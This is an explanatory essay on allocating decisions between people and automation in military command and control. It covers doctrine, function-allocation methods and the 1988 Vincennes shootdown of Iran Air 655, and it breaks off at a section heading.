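# Dividing roles and designing interfaces between people and machines in military command and control

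## Command, staff and machine in military headquarters

Military command and control (C2) is a commander's exercise of authority over assigned forces, together with the people, procedures and equipment the commander uses to do so. It covers collecting reports, working out what they mean, choosing what to do, issuing orders to troops, ships or aircraft, and finding out whether the orders worked.

Computers have done part of this work for decades. The U.S. Marine Corps' *MCDP 6 Command and Control*, a 1996 manual that the Corps still lists as current, gives steering a missile in flight as an example of control so fast and exact that only a computer can manage it, and devising tactics as an example of work that needs skilled people. Most military tasks fall somewhere between the two, and each requires role allocation, which means deciding whether a person or a machine does the task, who holds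 the authority and who answers for the outcome.

### Command and control

According to *ADP 6-0* (2019), the U.S. Army's main manual on command, only an individual can command, not a headquarters. The commander sets the purpose of an operation in a short statement, the commander's intent, which subordinates can act on when the plan breaks down. The commander also accepts risk. A frontal attack on a strong position may lose many lives and still be the right choice, because it pins the enemy in place while other forces go around the side. The commander is responsible for weighing the lives against the gain, and the Army calls it gambling to do so without a reasonable level of information about the outcome.

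Control means regulating forces so that their actions serve the commander's intent. Much of it involves things that can be measured, such as how fast a column moves, how much fuel it burns, and what a given shell does to a bridge. The U.S. Army therefore treats control as more science than art, and command as more art than science.

American doctrine is not quite consistent about the direction of control. Joint doctrine, as Air University's *Command and Control Terms of Reference* presents it, treats control as direction that flows from the commander to the forces. The U.S. Marine Corps prefers to think of control as feedback, the reports that show the commander the gap between the goal and the situation. On that view the commander is under control too, since news that a bridge has already fallen changes the next order. The Marine view is more useful for thinking about software, because so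 much military software collects, sorts and displays these reports.

Armed forces often describe the split, in rough terms, as machines taking over control while people keep command. Army Cyber Command is training AI agents (programs that pursue a goal through several steps on their own) for defined work roles in its units, while people keep the decisions that involve risk, according to TechRadar's *The US Army is training AI agents to work alongside human forces*. This split is harder to maintain than it looks, because a person or program that selects the reports reaching a commander also influences which risks the commander sees.

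### Why commanders have staffs

No one person can follow everything in a battle or make every decision, so a commander has a staff of officers and specialists who gather information, prepare options and coordinate orders. The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional study, describes the headquarters of a battlegroup, a mixed force of about 600 to 1,200 troops. Ten to fifteen people sit at folding tables in a tent, a room or an underground space, most of them using toughened laptops. They cover intelligence, operations, logistics, communications and other functions. The commander has around twenty years' experience and usually leaves the headquarters to be near the fighting once it starts.

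Larger headquarters divide their work by time horizon. Under the U.S. Army's *FM 6-0* (2014), since replaced, a division had one cell for current operations, one for medium-term adjustments and one for long-range plans. A brigade had no medium-term cell, and a battalion handled planning and current operations in a single cell. Staff officers worked in shifts and briefed their replacements on what had changed. They also met in working groups, which produced analysis and recommendations, and in boards, which made decisions under authority the commander had delegated.

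So delegation was routine long before commanders could delegate to software. Under U.S. Army doctrine, a commander can delegate authority but remains responsible for what subordinates do with it.

A commander mostly wants a staff's judgement about the facts. Each section keeps a running estimate, a continuous assessment of whether the operation is going as the commander intended and whether the force can support the next operation. According to an article in Small Wars Journal (2025), Army staffs often present raw data without the analysis a commander needs. More data does not solve this problem. The U.S. Marine Corps warned in 1996 that too much information is as bad as too little, and probably just as common.

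Headquarters have grown, which Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures* (2025) attributes to the extra information and decisions that came with air, space and information warfare. The article finds diminishing returns as more people have to coordinate. It draws on work at the Futures Lab of CSIS, a Washington think tank, as does Jensen and Strohmeyer's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*. Jensen and Strohmeyer argue that a staff model some 200 years old is too slow and should give way to smaller teams working with AI. Their recommendation calls for more caution than their criticism of the current model, because Strohmeyer works for the AI company Scale AI and the Pentagon's AI office supported the study.

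### One decision, from report to result

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* includes the case of a ground commander who wants to trap an enemy force by destroying a bridge at the right moment. Suppose a drone's radar picks up movement on the road. Software turns the radar returns into symbols, merges them with other reports and puts them on the common operational picture, the map the whole headquarters shares.

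The map can already be wrong at this point. In a fictional battle that the U.S. Marine Corps uses to teach this lesson, a general's wall screen shows six hours of heavy enemy helicopter traffic along a single route. The intelligence chief has had people check, and they found that the supposed helicopters are a row of power lines blowing in the wind.

An intelligence officer next interprets the movement, asking whether the column is heading for the bridge or for a fuel depot short of it. Software can help here too. The research organisation RAND notes that machine-learning models can now parse large amounts of data quickly, find patterns in them and propose actions. Jensen and Strohmeyer add that they can merge intelligence from many sources and refine threat assessments. In the Marine Corps' story, each computer-generated estimate of the enemy's position comes with a reliability figure. The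 highest is 45 percent and most are in the twenties and thirties, but the generals still use the estimates as grounds for a hunch.

The staff then prepares courses of action, which are worked-out options for carrying out the mission. One might be to strike the bridge from the air tonight, another to wait until the leading vehicles have crossed, and a third to leave the bridge standing and block the road beyond it. Logistics officers check the ammunition, and a military lawyer checks the strike against the law of war and the rules of engagement. AI can now draft courses of action too. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental system that does this.

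The commander picks an option, perhaps alters it, and accepts its risk. The staff writes a short order amending the existing one, and aircraft or guns strike the bridge. Someone then has to check whether the bridge is down. This may involve another sensor and other recognition software, and the result starts the next cycle. The U.S. Marine Corps describes the cycle as observe, orient, decide, act.

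For strikes, American forces use a more detailed version, which a student guide from the Joint Chiefs of Staff divides into six phases: objectives, target development, analysis of capabilities, the commander's decision, execution and assessment. The decision comes after three phases of staff work have settled which targets are on the list and what the file on each one contains. Platforms such as the Maven Smart System now support that earlier work, so a commander who approves every strike in person may still be choosing from a list that software did much to compile.

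### The control room and the planning cell

How much of this sequence a staff can follow depends on the time available. In a warship's combat information centre or the control station of a land-based missile battery, a small crew watches consoles while one officer holds the authority to fire. An approaching aircraft or missile may leave them only minutes or seconds to respond, so they don't write up courses of action, and the staff work is limited to a few spoken reports and the information on the display.

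The display shows tracks. A track is a combat system's record of one detected object, with its number, position, movement and assigned identity. A helicopter returning to its ship might appear as track 2107, forty kilometres north, closing at 120 knots, friendly. The position and speed are measured, but the identity is a judgement by an operator or a software rule, even though it appears beside the measurements and looks just as certain.

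Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment helps with that judgement by sending an aircraft a radio query and reading the coded reply. A valid reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly. Silence is weak evidence that it is an enemy, because a friendly jet with a broken transponder does not reply either.

Ground forces have the same problem. In the U.S. Marine Corps story, a lieutenant reports movement on his flank, where a friendly company should be, but the electronic map shows no friendly transmitters there. His captain can think of two explanations. Either the company is lost, or somebody has keyed the wrong code into all its radios. Opening fire would risk friendly fire, an attack on one's own or allied people or equipment. The captain sends an experienced sergeant to look, an option that a ship's crew facing a jet at 500 knots may not have.

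A planning or targeting cell in a headquarters normally has hours or days. The U.S. Air Force wants planners, pilots, intelligence analysts, lawyers and specialist "targeteers" all to contribute. It calls targeting deliberate when there is time to put the target into a plan, and dynamic when the target turns up too late for that. It also warns against equating deliberate targeting with fixed objects and dynamic targeting with moving ones. For example, a bridge may be a planned target until the enemy moves faster than expected and the headquarters needs a decision on it at once. For dynamic targets, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018) has a shorter sequence of find, fix, track, target and engage. A headquarters can therefore find itself working at close to control-room pace with tools and habits suited to slower work.

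### Relying on the screen

People in both kinds of room need situation awareness, which means knowing what is present, what it means and what it is likely to do next. A radar operator has it if she sees a fast aircraft, recognises it as a returning patrol and expects it to turn towards the carrier. A full screen does not guarantee this awareness. The U.S. Army distinguishes the shared picture from the understanding a commander reaches by applying judgement to it, and warns that delay, mistaken reports and enemy deception can corrupt the picture.

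Deciding how far to look behind the display requires calibrated trust, which means relying on a tool as much as its reliability in the case at hand warrants. An analyst is well calibrated if he accepts a vehicle detector's labels in open desert, where it seldom errs, and checks each one in a crowded town, where it often does. He could not tell where to check from the detector's average accuracy. Too little trust is also poor calibration, as when a crew switches off a reliable alarm after two false warnings.

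Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or lack of output, instead of checking the evidence oneself. For example, a watch officer might stop looking at the radar because no alarm has sounded. RAND warns that over-reliance on automated tools may erode professional judgement, and recommends that staffs train with degraded systems.

These terms matter even for a decision-support tool, which sorts, predicts or recommends while a person keeps the formal decision. Other machines can also act. A person is in the loop when the machine waits for approval, as when a launcher holds its missile until an officer presses the key. A person is on the loop when the machine proceeds unless someone stops it, as when a ship's gun in automatic mode fires at an incoming missile unless the crew intervenes. Engineers make finer distinctions, which they call levels of automation. Military writers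 sometimes use these terms loosely. The Cove, for example, describes a commander as "on the loop" when he only takes advice from an AI and makes every decision himself.

Human staffs also use on-the-loop supervision. The U.S. Army encourages subordinates to report what they intend to do and then do it unless the commander forbids it. When this works, it is because the commander and subordinate have trained together, share an understanding of the purpose, and can both be held to account. A person who supervises a machine this way needs other grounds for confidence, such as testing under realistic conditions or tight limits on where the machine may act.

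### Authority, information and time

"The human decides" can mean that a person has the formal authority to say yes or no, as shown on an organisation chart. It can also mean that the person has the information needed to judge, or enough time to use it, neither of which the chart shows.

Research on human control makes a similar division. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a study by the US National Academies, reports five conditions from a NATO working group. The person must have freedom of choice, be able to affect what the system does, have time to engage with it, understand the situation well enough, and be able to predict the system's behaviour and the effects of its surroundings. Understanding and prediction depend on information. Freedom of choice goes with authority, but the ability to affect the system also requires a working stop control, which no regulation can supply.

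A person can easily have authority, information or time without having all three. An officer in a targeting cell may have full authority to reject a target and an afternoon to consider it, but see only coordinates and a score on the screen. The officer in charge of a missile battery may have excellent data but only twelve seconds to decide. A junior analyst may know that the building in the picture is a clinic and have hours to spare, but have no power beyond telling someone senior.

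Commanders can also keep their formal authority while deferring to a machine in practice. The Cove imagines an AI adviser that has trained beside one commander for years. The commander begins to prefer its reading of the enemy to that of a young intelligence officer he met a few weeks ago. Then he is killed, and his successor inherits the adviser and instinctively defers to it, while remaining formally in command. This scenario is speculative, but a rule about authority would not cover such a shift because nobody's legal powers change.

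The U.S. Marine Corps regards the trade-off between information and time as the fundamental challenge of command and control. Collecting information takes time, during which earlier reports go out of date and the enemy acts. If software cuts an hour of sorting to a minute, the commander still has to choose whether to use the fifty-nine minutes saved to check the result or to issue the order sooner.

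The Cove's opinion article *90-Second War* argues that once the cycle from observation to action drops below ninety seconds, a human in the loop is a bottleneck, and people move to being on the loop. The ninety seconds are an analysts' projection. A larger problem is that the argument takes the tempo as given. That is fair for an incoming missile, because the enemy sets the pace and a slow approval may be worse than none. But when the target is a building on a target list, the attacker usually has far more control over how long the check can take.

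## Methods for deciding what people do and what machines do

Designers decide much of the division of work between people and machines years before a crew goes on watch, when they choose what a display shows and which actions require a key press. Engineers usually call this function allocation. It began with a comparison of what people and machines are good at, and most later methods try to account for something that comparison left out.

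### Fitts's list

In 1951, the psychologist Paul Fitts and nine co-authors compared the abilities of people and machines in a report on the future of air traffic control. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) gives all eleven statements of their comparison. People seemed better than the machines of the day at detecting faint light or sound, recognising patterns in light or sound, improvising, storing large amounts of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning from particular cases to a general rule, and exercising judgement. Machines seemed better at responding quickly and applying force precisely, doing repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, deductive reasoning, including calculation, and doing many things at once.

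Applying the list literally would mean giving each task to whichever does it better, a person or a machine. On a warship, for example, a machine would calculate an approaching aircraft's course and a person would judge whether its behaviour looked threatening.

Fitts and his colleagues wrote that nobody could foresee what machines would later be able to do, and they named cost, training and the upkeep of skills as other considerations. Their warning about future machines has held up. Computers now store far more than any person can, and software that labels vehicles in drone footage competes with people at seeing patterns, so at least two of the six human advantages they listed have gone or are in doubt.

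This reasoning still appears in military writing. Barton and Chuprevich, two U.S. Marine Corps majors, argue in their thesis *Exploring the Potential of a Machine Teammate* (2022) that team designs should use a machine's strengths to compensate for human weaknesses. They open with a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when an early-warning system in Greenland reported Soviet missiles with 99.9 percent certainty and its operators worked out that it was tracking the rising moon. The machine detected and the people judged, which matches the list's division of work. But the operators could judge correctly only because they had a way to find out what the radar was detecting and enough time to use it, and the list includes neither condition.

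Critics also point out that the list doesn't help with tasks that people and machines both do well, or that neither does well, and that it assigns each task permanently. Identifying a distant aircraft from radar alone may be a task that neither does well. De Winter and Dodou reply that critics have mistaken a theory for a design method. In their view, the list gives a simple explanation, across many fields, of which tasks people have automated: those that machines perform better. This is a fair defence of the list as history, but it accepts that the list leaves out most of what the designer of a combat system would want to know.

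### Ten levels of automation

A designer who has decided to use a machine for a task still has to decide how far it goes before a person steps in. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, faced this problem with underwater vehicles that search for and recover objects. An operator supervises such a vehicle from a distance while it does part of the work by itself. Their scale of ten levels, in simplified wording, runs as follows:

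1. The person does everything.
2. The machine lists all the options.
3. The machine narrows them to a few.
4. The machine suggests one.
5. The machine carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The machine gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The machine acts, then informs the person.
8. The machine acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. The machine acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person.
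10. The machine acts alone and ignores the person.

The boundary between levels 5 and 6 separates a human in the loop from a human on the loop. This distinction matters a great deal in air defence, and the operating modes of the Patriot missile system differ roughly along this line. From level 7 upwards, the person learns of an action only after the machine has taken it.

The scale defines authority precisely, which makes it useful for writing rules, but it gives a whole system one number. No single level can describe a ship's combat system that collects and merges radar reports without human help but fires only when an officer approves.

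Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, quote a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on several airlines that based their cockpit policies on a fixed, ordered set of automation levels. The airlines later revised these policies because pilots switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features separately, in combinations that do not form an ordered set. Jamieson and Skraaning also describe a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling where a speaker asked whether anyone present found the levels useful, and nobody did.

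### A level for each stage

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) kept the idea of levels but split the task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting. Each stage gets its own level, so the combat system above would have a high level of automation for gathering information and a lower one for acting.

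The model also includes a procedure for choosing a level of automation. The designer picks a provisional level for a stage and assesses how it would affect the person's mental workload, situation awareness, vigilance and skill. If the effects are acceptable, the designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong decision or action would cause. If either assessment is unfavorable, the designer tries another level.

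For military work, this procedure tends to result in heavy automation of the first two stages and less of the third. Begum and Aqlan (2025), in *Function Allocation in Human-Machine Teaming*, describe a framework for command and control in which machines gather and analyse information, while decisions are only moderately automated. In simulations, the framework improved operators' performance and situation awareness and balanced their workload.

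The National Academies give similar advice, based on a wider set of experiments. AI is least likely to leave people "out of the loop", or too detached from the situation to take over quickly, when it helps them understand events, and most likely to do so when it runs a whole function, from gathering information to acting on it. Intermediate levels of automation reduce the problem somewhat but usually don't solve it.

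### An unknown aircraft approaches a ship

Suppose a ship's radar picks up an aircraft 60 nautical miles away, flying straight towards the ship at 300 knots. It does not reply to IFF queries. The commander wants to decide what to do before it comes within 20 nautical miles, which leaves eight minutes. A watch officer runs the consoles and reports to the commander, who alone can authorise a missile launch. Neither of them knows that the aircraft is a medical charter flight with a failed transponder.

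The ship could have either of two systems. One sorts the evidence for the crew, and the other recommends a response.

| Stage | Sorting system | Recommending system |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | The machine merges the reports into one track. The watch officer can open each report. | The machine merges the reports and hides those it rates as unreliable. |
| Analysing | The machine shows speed, height and route beside typical values for airliners, patrol aircraft and fighters. The watch officer assigns the identity. | The machine labels the track "probable hostile, 80 percent". The watch officer passes this on. |
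| Deciding | The machine lists every response the rules of engagement allow. The watch officer recommends one and the commander chooses. | The machine recommends one response. The commander accepts or rejects it. |
| Acting | The machine fires only if the commander approves. | The machine fires only if the commander approves. |

Both systems keep a human in the loop, and both sit at level 5 for the act of firing.

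With the sorting system, the watch officer can see that the main reason to think the aircraft is hostile is its silence, which is weak evidence. He can also see that its speed, 300 knots, is slow for an attacking jet, and he can call it on an emergency radio frequency. The commander can't examine every report herself, but she can ask the watch officer why he chose a label and get an answer from someone who has looked at the evidence.

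With the recommending system, the watch officer can check that the recommendation refers to the right track and open whatever reports the machine has left visible, but his job doesn't require him to do either. The commander can compare the recommendation with the rules of engagement and the ship's position, but she cannot tell that the missing IFF reply accounts for most of the 80 percent. If she asks the watch officer for a second opinion, he will probably read her the same label. She may then take their agreement for confirmation, even though both are relying on the same source.

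The four stages also overlap here. Identifying a track is formally part of analysis, but once the track is labeled "hostile", few responses still look reasonable. Heavily automating analysis can therefore automate more of the decision than designers intended, even if they automate the decision stage only lightly.

The recommending system is faster. If the watch officer needs three minutes to sort the evidence, the commander has five left, whereas a machine that labels the track in seconds leaves her almost all eight. The extra time helps little with the charter flight, because the crew has less information to check the label against. With a missile at 1,200 knots it could save the ship, because the missile covers the same 40 miles in two minutes and would cross the line before the watch officer finished sorting.

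### Coactive design

A designer can use the stage model to see where the recommending system is heavily automated, but not to find a fix other than reducing the automation. Coactive design, which Matt Johnson and colleagues developed for people working with robots, starts from how people and machines depend on each other.

The designer first breaks the job into small tasks and lists what each requires, such as a sensor, some knowledge or a skill. For each task, the designer asks whether the person or the machine could do it alone, how reliably, and whether the other could help. Wherever help is necessary or useful, the designer works out what the person and the machine each need in order to observe the relevant part of the other's work, predict what the other will do next, and direct the other, meaning change its behaviour.

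Identification on the ship suits this treatment. The machine can label the track alone, but not reliably, and the watch officer can make the result more reliable with a radio call. He therefore needs to observe which evidence produced the label and predict what would change it, for instance that a descent towards the ship would raise the figure to 95 percent. He also needs to direct the machine by entering that the pilot has answered and identified a medical flight, so that the recommendation changes too. The machine must be able to receive what the crew learns by voice, or it will go on recommending an attack on an aircraft that the watch officer has just spoken to.

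These repairs consist of a panel showing the evidence and a field for entering new facts. They do not change the machine's speed, and they hardly change the level of automation at any stage. This is a strong argument for using the method on combat systems, because a crew facing a fast missile may not have time to work with less automation.

However, the method requires a lot of information. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, notes that it needs a planned workflow and data on what each party can do. He says it belongs in detailed design and prototype testing, after engineers have settled the basic concept. The National Academies call this line of work promising but find few engineering methods for analyzing how people and machines interact this closely.

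### The substitution objection

In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, Dekker and Woods (2002) reject the question of whether a person or a machine should do each task. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at", a nickname for Fitts's list.) They argue that the question rests on the assumption that a designer can give a person's task to a machine without changing the rest of the work. In practice, automation transforms the work, and people have to adapt their skills and routines. Dekker and Woods would rather ask how to make people and machines "get along together".

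When a recommending system takes over identification, the rest of the watch officer's job changes too. He now monitors the system's labels, explains them to the commander and has to catch the rare one that is wrong, without the practice he used to get from identifying dozens of ordinary aircraft on every watch. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) described automated jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". A later critique, *The ironies of human factors* (2025), traces the problem to the field's beginnings. It argues that Fitts and his successors compared people with machines and then used training, design and automation to make people perform more like machines.

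Dekker and Woods are right about the watch officer, and few of their opponents would deny it. Parasuraman and colleagues had written two years earlier that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", and they made those changes the main test in their procedure. The two sides disagree about whether levels of automation help a designer who already accepts that automation changes what people do.

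David Kaber and Mica Endsley, two engineers who had built their own scales, argued in 2018 that levels of automation are useful. The National Academies summarise their case in four points. Levels give vague words such as "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning. They let researchers study systematically how automation affects workload, situation awareness and performance. A system can move between levels as it runs. Designers have to make the choices that levels describe, whether or not they use levels.

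The last point is the hardest to answer. However well a crew and its system work together, someone has to decide whether the system needs approval before launching a missile. A level of automation expresses that decision in a form that a commander can order and an inspector can check.

The claim about studying effects has weaker support. Its main support is a 2014 analysis of 18 experiments, in which Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation improves performance when the automation works and tends to worsen it when the automation fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. In those four, the degree of automation mostly did not correlate with performance, workload or situation awareness. Among air traffic controllers, it did not correlate with any measure. In Jamieson and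 Skraaning's own experiment, with licensed nuclear plant operators in a full simulator, situation awareness was better with more automation, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

These zeros do not prove that there was no effect. The analysis ranked conditions by whether they differed to a statistically significant degree, so a small experiment that misses a real effect also scores zero, and Jamieson and Skraaning themselves have doubts about the ranking method. Still, anyone who uses experiments on students with a few hours' practice to predict how a trained crew will behave bears the burden of proof. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a 1985 review by Price, who said that function allocation needed large amounts of human performance data calibrated to each new design, and that such data would probably never exist.

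Sheridan helped invent the ten levels of automation but has modest hopes for them. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* quotes his view that a science of function allocation may be unachievable and that the design of large systems will stay mostly a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

Kaber has since proposed that engineers use levels of automation early on, to identify feasible divisions of work, and coactive design later, to refine them with prototypes. This seems sensible for military systems. A level can record what the machine may do without a person's approval, but engineers need the closer analysis of coactive design, and trials with working crews, to find out whether that person can make an informed decision.

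### Assigning tasks or holding a role

All these methods divide up tasks, but a team also needs to know whether one member assigns them as they arise. Researchers tested this in a 2019 experiment with 24 participants. Each worked with either a human teammate or a software agent to manage several simulated unmanned vehicles defending a base.

In the "operator-driven" structure, the participant supervised and directed the teammate's work. In the "role-driven" structure, the participant and the teammate each did the tasks that belonged to their own role. Each participant completed four 30-minute trials, covering both structures at two levels of mission complexity.

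Teams performed better on every measure and had a lower workload under the role-driven structure. Teams with a software agent performed as well as all-human teams, though the human pairs communicated more and participants rated human teammates higher for trust and reliability.

The result on structure is firmer because every participant tried both structures. The comparison of teammates split 24 participants into two groups, and a sample that small can easily miss a real difference. If performance was equal, the lower trust in the software looks poorly calibrated.

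Two hours of trials also can't reproduce the familiarity that holds a military team together. RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025) describes small units whose soldiers recognize each other in the dark by silhouette and gait, and staffs that have learned their commander's habits over time. It concludes that the Army will have to adapt civilian examples substantially before it pairs soldiers with AI.

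### Fixed and changing allocation

The same ship needed one division of work between people and machines for the slow charter flight and another for the fast missile. An obvious response is to let the division change with the situation. Engineers call automation adaptive when the system changes the level of automation, and adaptable when the operator does.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System in U.S. Air Force fighters is an adaptive system that takes over the controls when a crash into terrain is imminent, then returns them to the pilot. The National Academies credit it with saving several lives but note that pilots may become complacent. The system suits its task unusually well because no pilot wants to hit the ground and the correct action is never in dispute, whereas the correct response to an unidentified aircraft is less certain.

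In comparisons of the two approaches, operators have generally done better when they controlled the changes themselves. A 2021 review by Calhoun, which the National Academies cite, found that adaptable automation had advantages in workload, performance and operators' preference, although the review had few studies to draw on. Operators who choose the level of automation can prepare for the change, but they may be too busy to make it when they need it most.

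The base-defence experiment is consistent with this, although it compared something else. Participants did better when they did not have to direct a teammate, which is itself work. A partial remedy is a playbook, a set of prepared behaviours, or "plays", that an operator can each start with a single command. In experiments with unmanned vehicles, playbooks reduced workload, even in conditions the plays were not designed for.

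Military crews also seem to benefit from some flexibility. In another experiment, 28 military personnel completed ten missions, alternately with and without software that prompted them to switch tasks and allowed flexible allocation. They performed better for the same effort with the software, though the benefit varied between roles and teams. Because the prompts and the flexible allocation were only tested together, it is unclear which of them helped.

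Most proposals for reassigning tasks between people and machines as conditions change have not been tested outside simulation. In their review, Begum and Aqlan found 149 relevant papers from 2000 to 2024 and examined 17 closely. Several of the 17 describe software that reassigns tasks according to the operator's workload, trust in the machine or the risk involved. Nearly all the tests the review mentions for this software were simulated.

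For the ship, simulation does not settle what happens in the seconds around a change in the division of work. A commander cannot weigh up a new one in two minutes, so she would have to choose the conditions for it in advance or let the machine switch by itself. If it switches by itself, the watch officer has to notice the switch and that the identity on his screen no longer comes from him. The National Academies list such transitions among the problems that still need research, including when they should occur and who should start them.

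## Two mistaken shootdowns by Aegis warships, 1988 and 2024

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. On 22 December 2024 another American cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down a US Navy fighter over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. Both ships used the Aegis combat system, and on both the captain decided to fire, so the two shootdowns would rank the same on the ten-level scale of automation. The crews made their errors earlier, while identifying the aircraft.

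### How Aegis builds a track

Aegis connects a warship's radar, computers, displays and missiles. Its SPY-1 radar detects an object and measures its position. The command-and-decision computers then open a track for the object and attach any IFF reply they can match to it. A radio data link shares the track with other ships, so that several crews can follow the object under the same track number.

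People assign identities to the aircraft that Aegis tracks. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it tracked. Vincennes' radar operators could not even tell a large aircraft from a small one. IFF replies narrowed the possibilities a little, since only military aircraft used Modes I and II, but any aircraft, civil or military, could reply in Mode III.

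Vincennes' crew saw this information in several places. Four screens, each 42 inches square, showed the captain and his senior officers the tactical picture as symbols. Each symbol had a line showing speed and direction, and room for a short typed label. Operators also had a small character readout at their consoles. When an operator selected, or "hooked", a track, the readout listed its number, identity, course, speed, altitude, range, bearing and IFF replies. Some operators also had a remote control indicator, which displayed IFF replies from a chosen area, including replies that the computers had not matched to any track.

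In the combat information centre, an identification supervisor interpreted IFF replies and checked flight schedules. A tactical information coordinator reported track data over a voice circuit that the senior operators shared. The ship's anti-air warfare coordinator was in charge of the air-defence consoles. For the Persian Gulf, Captain Will Rogers had also seated his best air-defence officer on his left. That officer's post, with the call sign Golf Whiskey, was to coordinate air defence for the whole force and advise Rogers.

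Rogers practised command by negation, meaning his officers acted unless he overruled them. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, observed that this made Rogers rely more heavily on Golf Whiskey. Rogers' habit of leaving the readouts to his operators, who he said were better trained to use them, had the same effect.

### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

Iran and Iraq were at war in 1988, and both were attacking merchant ships in the Gulf. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both its air force and airliners. American intelligence had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July. On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired on Vincennes' helicopter, and at 06:43 GMT Vincennes and the frigate Elmer Montgomery opened fire on a group of boats. When one of the cruiser's two guns jammed, the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring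 the other to bear, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks and consoles.

Iran Air 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai at 06:47, 27 minutes late. Aegis picked it up at 47 nautical miles, heading towards the ship. An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy", and the identification supervisor looked through the schedule of commercial flights.

The supervisor then made a mistake with the IFF box. He hooked the aircraft as it left the airfield and kept it hooked for almost 90 seconds. The hook followed the aircraft towards the ship, but the box kept receiving signals from the area around Bandar Abbas, because an operator had to move its range setting by hand. It displayed a Mode II reply, code 1100, which the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that the reply could have come from a military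 aircraft on the ground. Atmospheric conditions that morning trapped radio signals near the surface and carried them further than usual.

At 06:50 the supervisor announced a possible F-14 on the voice circuit. The Aegis computers held only Mode III replies for this track, never Mode II. The airliner transmitted Mode III code 6760 from take-off until the missiles hit it.

The tactical information coordinator queried the aircraft again and got only Mode III, but the F-14 identification remained. Another operator typed "F-14" beside the symbol on the large screen. Golf Whiskey reported an inbound Iranian F-14 to the task force commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, in Bahrain, and said the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. Admiral Less agreed but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. Someone in the combat information centre jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR",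 meaning a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it.

Vincennes sent repeated warnings on the military and international distress frequencies and got no answer. Fogarty found the warnings ambiguous because they did not make clear which aircraft the ship was calling. He also thought the airliner's pilot, busy with the climb and with two sets of air traffic controllers, was probably not listening to the distress frequency. When the aircraft was 20 miles away, Rogers held his fire because nobody had detected a fighter's radar. He had the ship's missile-guidance radar pointed at the aircraft. A fighter would normally have detected that beam and might have turned away. Airliners normally carry no equipment to detect it, so the crew could infer little from the lack of reaction.

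The coordinator's spoken reports of range and altitude were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, when he began reporting that it was descending. Three other operators supported him, though it is unclear whether they had reached that view independently. Golf Whiskey reported the descent to Rogers as fact. Crowe estimated that 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire. Two missiles hit the airliner eight miles from the ship, at 13,500 feet, while it was still climbing.

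The account that Vincennes sent that evening differed from the ship's own recordings on almost every point.

| | Vincennes' report | Aegis recording at about the time of launch |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 7,800 feet | 12,950 feet |
| Vertical movement | Descending | Climbing |
| Speed | 445 knots | 385 knots |
| Mode II reply | Code 1100 | None |
| Mode III reply | Code 6675 | Code 6760 |

Fogarty traced one operator's memory of 7,800 feet to the altitude of the falling wreckage 33 seconds after the first missile struck. Crowe repeated the crew's errors to the public in his first statement, saying the aircraft was diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* contrasts that statement with Fogarty's findings.

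### The change of track number

Vincennes first reported the airliner over the data link as track 4474. The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft under the number 4131. According to a U.S. Naval Institute article that drew on interviews with both captains, Vincennes then dropped its own number and adopted the Sides number. The tactical information coordinator remembered the change happening when the aircraft was more than 30 miles away.

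A change like this is risky because someone may keep using the old number. At 06:52 one operator on Vincennes selected the old number, 4474, for five seconds. By then it belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots.

Fogarty ruled out a crossover, in which two aircraft carry the same number at the same time, because no second aircraft had carried 4131. That does not rule out a simpler mistake, in which someone asked for 4474 and read out another aircraft's data. The other aircraft's speed of 448 knots is close to the 445 and 450 knots that two operators later remembered for the airliner. But the reconstruction does not link track 4474 to the man who reported the descent, and an altitude of 11,900 feet would not in itself have suggested a dive. The change of number may have added to the confusion, but the evidence does not show that it was the cause.

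### Where the altitude appeared

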